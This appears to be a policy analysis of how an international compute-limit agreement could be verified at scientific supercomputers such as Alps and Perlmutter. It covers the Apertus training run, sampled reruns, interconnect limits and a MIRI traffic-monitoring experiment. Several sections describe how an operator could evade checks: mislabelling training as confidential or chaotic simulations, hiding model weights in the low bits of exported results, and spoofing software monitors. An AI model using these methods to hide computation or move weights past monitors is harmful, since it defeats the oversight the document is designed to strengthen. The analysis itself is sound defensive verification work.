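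| Field | Node-hours in 2025 | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Physics | 2,687,805 | 35% |
| Chemistry and materials | 2,195,622 | 29% |
| Earth and environmental science | 1,460,718 | 19% |
| Mechanics and engineering | 558,979 | 7% |
| Life science | 542,706 | 7% |
| Computer science | 131,583 | 2% |

These 7.6 million node-hours are at most a third of what the machine offers, since 2,688 nodes running all year would provide 23.5 million. The rest includes the training of Apertus, whose largest version, with 70 billion parameters, took about three months and more than 6 million chip-hours, or 1.5 million node-hours. That is slightly more than the table's total for earth science. The computer science row is far too small to include it, so the run evidently belonged to a different programme. The run wasn't hidden, and the developers published their code and data, but a foreign analyst who relied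 on the User Lab's statistics would have missed it.

It was also a large run by the standard of the example agreement. Coles and colleagues measured about 723 tokens a second per chip. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so each chip performed about

723 × 6 × 70 billion ≈ 3.0 × 10^14 operations a second

Over 6 million chip-hours this comes to about 6.6 × 10^24 operations, two-thirds of the 10^25 limit. The true figure may be a little lower because the early runs were slower. At the same speed, all 10,752 chips together would reach the limit in about 35 days.

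### Hundreds of programs instead of a few models

A company that serves a language model runs a small number of programs repeatedly, and the designs for taps and recomputation rely on this. On Alps, however, users of the machine-learning platform bring their own software in containers. To repeat one of their jobs, a verifier would need the container, the input files, the settings and a way to decide whether the new result matches the original.

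For many simulations that decision is hard. Weather and the motion of molecules are chaotic, so a rounding difference in the last digit grows until two correct runs of the same simulation end in different states. The verifier could avoid this by starting from a saved intermediate state and repeating only a short stretch. Baker and colleagues suggest a similar approach for non-AI work, based on proof-of-learning, which checks AI training from saved snapshots much like Shavit's scheme. They don't specify a protocol for any particular simulation code.

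Large jobs can also be too big to repeat in full. Each GH200 chip on Alps has 96 gigabytes of fast memory (*Democratizing AI*, 2025), so a job on 4,096 chips can have a state of up to 393 terabytes. A sealed room with a few dozen chips couldn't hold it. The verifier might instead repeat one chip's share of the job, if someone had recorded everything that chip received from its neighbours. At full network speed, the chip receives 1.5 terabytes a minute. Recording this seems feasible for a small sample, but it requires taps on the internal network, where recording is hardest.

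The results are a bigger worry, because an operator could hide data in them. Suppose a climate group exports a 10-terabyte file of 64-bit numbers. The last 8 bits of each number are usually far smaller than the simulation's error, so an operator could overwrite them and no scientist would see a difference in the graphs. Those bits add up to 1.25 terabytes, enough for a one-terabyte AI model. CSCS's external connection of 400 gigabits a second could carry the file in 200 seconds. In the earlier example of an AI centre with a tap and approximate recomputation, smuggling out the same model took 46 days.

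A bit-for-bit rerun of the last few steps would expose the overwritten digits, but a check that tolerates small differences would not. An agreement could require centres to round off doubtful digits before export, much as the active warden overwrites packet headers. Somebody would then have to decide how many digits scientists need from each of hundreds of codes.

Legitimate engineering work also interferes with the other checks. While training Apertus, the centre's staff patched Nvidia's driver to work around a bug that kept crashing nodes. A verifier who compared the software's hashes with a list of approved versions would probably have seen a mismatch. The staff also used a setting called vBoost, which moves electrical power from a chip's memory to its processing cores. This produced more tokens from the same power, so a verifier who estimates operations from power use would need to know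 which jobs used the setting.

Chip-hours are just as difficult to interpret. According to Baker and colleagues, a chip's utilisation can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the program. They propose that the verifier assume efficient programs and give technical help to honest operators who fall short. That is reasonable for an AI company with a few large models, but at NERSC it could mean tuning the software of more than a thousand projects. Speed also changes from day to day. Other people's jobs on the shared file system slowed the Apertus run, and *Democratizing AI* reports large differences between runs on Perlmutter and Alps even when the researchers had reserved the entire system. An operator that books extra hours to hide work could therefore blame the file system.

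Some users also have secrets. The centre's director, Thomas Schulthess, told ITPro that separate clusters for different communities maintain "the necessary confidentiality" (*Swiss supercomputer Alps comes online, aimed at complex AI development*). Open inspection is the simplest option that Baker and colleagues list for simulations, but it suits only work that isn't sensitive. Another of their options is to move simulations to processors that aren't specialised for AI. Secret jobs could run on Perlmutter's 3,072 nodes without GPUs, though many would run much more slowly. By Deslippe's figures, an A100 GPU reads its memory about 12 times as fast as an older Intel processor.

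### Limiting the traffic between chips

A verifier might not need to understand the programs if it could make large-scale training impractical. An interconnect limit does this by capping how much data groups of chips can exchange. Copies of a model must keep sharing updates during training, but once trained they only need to receive questions and send answers.

Scher and Thiergart work out a possible limit using Llama 3.1, a model with 405 billion parameters, on groups of 128 chips that they call pods:

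1. At each training step, a pod sends and receives about 812 gigabytes of updates. A step takes 6.2 seconds, so this requires 131 gigabytes a second in each direction.
2. A pod that only answers questions needs about 85 kilobytes a second, roughly 1.5 million times less.
3. A determined cheat could exchange updates 100 times less often and compress them 100-fold. Training would then need 13.1 megabytes a second.
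4. To make even this training about 100 times slower, they set the limit at one megabit (125 kilobytes) a second.

They treat the result as an illustration, because the compression figure is a rough guess and better methods may appear.

MIRI tried the idea in July 2026 on two rented nodes with two A100 chips each, joined by 100-gigabit Ethernet. The researchers ran several AI programs and recorded the traffic between the nodes:

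| Program | Traffic between the nodes |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary training of two language models | 2 to 3 gigabytes a second |
| DiLoCo training, with an exchange every 500 steps | Nothing for long periods, then bursts of 150 to 200 megabytes a second |
| Answering questions in text | About 10 kilobytes a second |
| Generating images | Peaks of about 700 kilobytes a second |

DiLoCo reduced the total traffic from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but its bursts still triggered an alarm set at one megabyte a second. Video generation stayed below that level. Loading a model onto the chips exceeded it, so a real system would need an exception. Loading Llama 3.1 through Scher and Thiergart's limit would take about 75 days, so they suggest a physical switch that opens the fast connection occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours.

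The experiment supports the basic idea, but the gap may be narrower in practice. MIRI's main text test ran the model on a single node, whereas commercial services often spread one model over many. The alarm level is also eight times Scher and Thiergart's limit and, if applied to their pods, would slow the compressed training run only about 13-fold. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns largely from its own trial answers, needs less traffic for the same amount of computing, but MIRI left that case for later work.

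MIRI calls this version "trivially spoofable" because the monitoring software ran on the computers it was monitoring. A treaty would need physical limits, and Scher and Thiergart propose special network equipment, cameras, inspections and metal enclosures that block radio signals. MIRI says Amodo has built a prototype that limits traffic at the level of a single server tray. None of this hardware has to distinguish a simulation from a training run. MIRI says it did not test weather simulation.

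### A weather model behind the limit

Rough arithmetic suggests that the limit would stop a weather model almost completely. Suppose the model divides the atmosphere into blocks and gives one to each node. A block has 500 cells along each edge, and each cell has ten numbers of 8 bytes. After every step, a node has to send the outermost layer of cells on each of the six faces to its neighbours:

6 × 500 × 500 × 80 bytes = 120 megabytes

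At ten steps a second, this is 1.2 gigabytes a second, about half of what MIRI measured for training. At one megabyte a second, each exchange would take two minutes instead of a fraction of a second, and a one-day job would take more than three years.

The weather model has to exchange data at every step because air flows from one block into the next, so it can't save up its exchanges as DiLoCo does. Tightening a limit on these exchanges would therefore stop ordinary simulation before it stopped disguised training.

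Pods offer a compromise in which groups of 128 chips keep full speed internally, so small simulations would run as before. At the speed assumed for the example machine, one pod would need about six years to complete 10^25 operations. But the largest simulations would not fit in a pod. CSCS (2025) describes an astrophysics code that ran on 16,416 GPUs of LUMI, where Jakobsche and colleagues tested SIREN. That figure probably counts each two-part chip twice, but even half of it is 64 pods.

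Limiting the traffic between jobs might work better. Unrelated projects have almost no reason to exchange data, so the weather model could still use any number of nodes. But if an operator disguised one training run as 64 small ones from different groups, those jobs could not exchange updates directly. This matters where small-model training is legal, because each of the 64 jobs looks permitted by itself. One weakness is that the verifier would rely on the operator's scheduler to show which nodes belong to a job. The disguised jobs could also exchange updates through shared files, unless the verifier also watched the storage system.

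### Three ways to run the checks

A verifier could accept the operator's records as they are. It could treat them as a declaration and test them with its own power meters, chip counts and sampled reruns. Or it could insist that all AI work move to a separate partition with network taps, and limit what the rest of the machine can do. The three arrangements compare as follows:

| | Operator's records alone | Records tested from outside | Separate AI partition |
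| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Declared chips still present | Operator's word | Established by inspection | Established by inspection |
| Total electricity used | Operator's word | Measured | Measured |
| Job matches its label | Operator's word | Tested for sampled jobs that can be repeated | Tested for AI work; simulations as in the previous column |
| No hidden run of 10^25 operations | Not established | Likely, if little work is exempt from reruns | Stronger evidence, if the physical limits hold |
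| No model smuggled out | Not established | Not established | Difficult from the AI side, possible in simulation results |
| Experimental support | Tests of monitoring for ordinary misuse | One H200 chip for power; no reruns of mixed scientific work | Four chips for traffic limits; a software simulation of the tap |

The entries on what each arrangement can establish are based on reasoning, because nobody has tested any of the three against a dishonest operator on a scientific machine.

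The operator can evade sampled reruns because it chooses the labels, and it would choose those that the verifier can't test. It would log the hidden run as confidential work, or as a chaotic simulation for which nobody has saved intermediate states. If even three reruns in ten could expose a false label, 30 random checks would have about a 95% chance of finding one, because a run of 10^25 operations within 90 days takes up about 32% of the example machine's chip-hours.

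The agreement therefore has to limit the share of the machine's time spent on jobs that outsiders cannot check. At 40% utilisation, the example machine performs about 1.3 × 10^26 operations a year, so that share has to stay below 8%. This limit may be the most useful number for negotiators, because the scientists can still decide which work to keep secret.

The separate partition is more promising but requires new cabling. Coles and colleagues describe the boundary between platforms on Alps as "logical rather than physical". Staff move nodes between platforms by relabelling and reconfiguring them, as they did to speed up the Apertus run. A verifier would need a boundary that an inspector can see, with every cable across it passing through a tap.

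Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 chips go into the tapped partition, and the other 8,000 run simulations in pods of 128. Once a quarter, an inspector opens the fast connections among all 8,000 for a week so that the largest simulations can run. If the operator used all four weeks in a year for secret training, it would complete about 7.7 × 10^24 operations. Between those weeks, it could continue the same run inside one pod and add another 1.5 × 10^24. The total is just below the limit, but two pods cooperating through the slow connection would exceed it, so opening the fast connections for five days a quarter would be safer than seven.

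A split like this also has a drawback for the scientists. Deslippe explains that Doudna, the machine due to follow Perlmutter in 2027, is meant to combine simulations, experimental data and AI in one continuous workflow. NERSC already takes in tens of terabytes of experimental data a day. Every transfer between the two sides would have to pass through the tap, and the operator would have to be able to explain it.

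Testing the records from outside is the better first step, because it needs no changes to the network and its failures would show which jobs cause trouble. The partition makes sense for new machines, whose designers can still decide where the cables go.

### What the operator's records can still do

Some violations happen without the government's knowledge. A research group might divide a forbidden run into small jobs and spread them over several accounts. The inspected state then has its own reason to find the culprits, and the operator's telemetry serves its intended purpose. CSCS is building searchable catalogues that combine temperature, network and application data to help engineers quickly find the cause of a slowdown. The catalogues would also help them find accounts running suspiciously similar jobs.

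The records also help inspectors decide where to look. The Apertus team used a scheduler setting that started each job only after the previous one had ended, so the run left a long chain of similar jobs. An inspector could ask for a list of every such chain that used more than 500 chips. The operator could falsify the list, so the random checks of chip-hours are still necessary.

A detailed record is also harder to falsify than a short one. At its largest scale, the Apertus training run saved its state about every 24 minutes and read 63 terabytes of prepared text from about 2,800 files. An operator that relabelled such a run as a climate simulation would have to invent a grid, a time step and an output schedule that fit the same disk traffic. Each save slows the computation slightly, so the verifier's own power meter might also record a dip. If the invented schedule had hourly output but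 the meter showed a dip every 24 minutes, the operator would have to explain the difference.

Users abroad can help a verifier check part of the operator's job records. CSCS's *User Lab Projects* lists investigators' names, institutions and project titles. They include a physicist at the University of Cyprus and a computer scientist at the University of Maryland who is training a large model for code retrieval. A verifier could ask them whether they ran the jobs recorded in their names, and they would have their own copies of the results. International institutions used 691,226 node-hours in 2025, 9% of the User Lab's total but only about 3% of the whole machine's, and an operator falsifying its records would put the false entries under domestic names.

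Publications cover more of the work. NERSC counted over 2,400 refereed papers that acknowledged it in 2024, about two per project. A paper shows that the research was done and often indicates how demanding it was. But it may appear a year or more after the computing, and it rarely accounts for every hour used. Secret projects produce no papers. Even so, it would be sensible to ask about a project that used a million node-hours and published nothing for three years.

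Outsiders sometimes notice a centre's activity without looking for it. While preparing Apertus, researchers at CSCS sent so many automated requests to websites that internet providers raised alarms about a possible attack. The providers saw the traffic only because it left the centre, and a state that wanted to hide its training could bring the data in on disks.

### Should scientific machines be exempt?

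Because scientific machines are so hard to check, negotiators may want to leave them out of the agreement, and there are reasonable arguments for doing so. Companies and governments have announced AI centres with around 100,000 chips, ten times as many as Alps has. Most of the User Lab's time goes to physics, chemistry and earth science, and the work is open to foreign colleagues. Inspectors would cost money and slow down research that has nothing to do with the agreement. Scher and Thiergart themselves suggest excluding facilities that can't support large training runs.

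Alps can support them, as training Apertus took about a quarter of the machine's chip-hours over three months. Alps is not unusual among scientific machines, since *Democratizing AI* describes training language models on it and on two American supercomputers, Perlmutter and Frontier. Scher and Thiergart warn that sites with perhaps 5,000 chips could combine in one distributed run, so a verifier may have to monitor fairly small centres. They also cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of AI ability falls by about a factor of three each year, so a machine that seems harmless when the agreement begins could become dangerous even if no chips are added.

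An exemption would also give a government that wanted to hide a training run a good reason to buy its next 10,000 chips for a national laboratory and call the project climate research.

The exemption is much easier to defend for machines without AI chips, and for the parts of mixed machines that have none. Inspectors can confirm that there are no AI chips by looking at the hardware, so users' programs can remain private. For a machine like Alps, an agreement could offer lighter checks if only a small share of its computing is uncheckable, with the threshold tied to the number and speed of its chips. The agreement should not exempt a centre by name, because centres replace their machines. NERSC, for example, expects Doudna, the successor to Perlmutter, to have more than ten times Perlmutter's performance.
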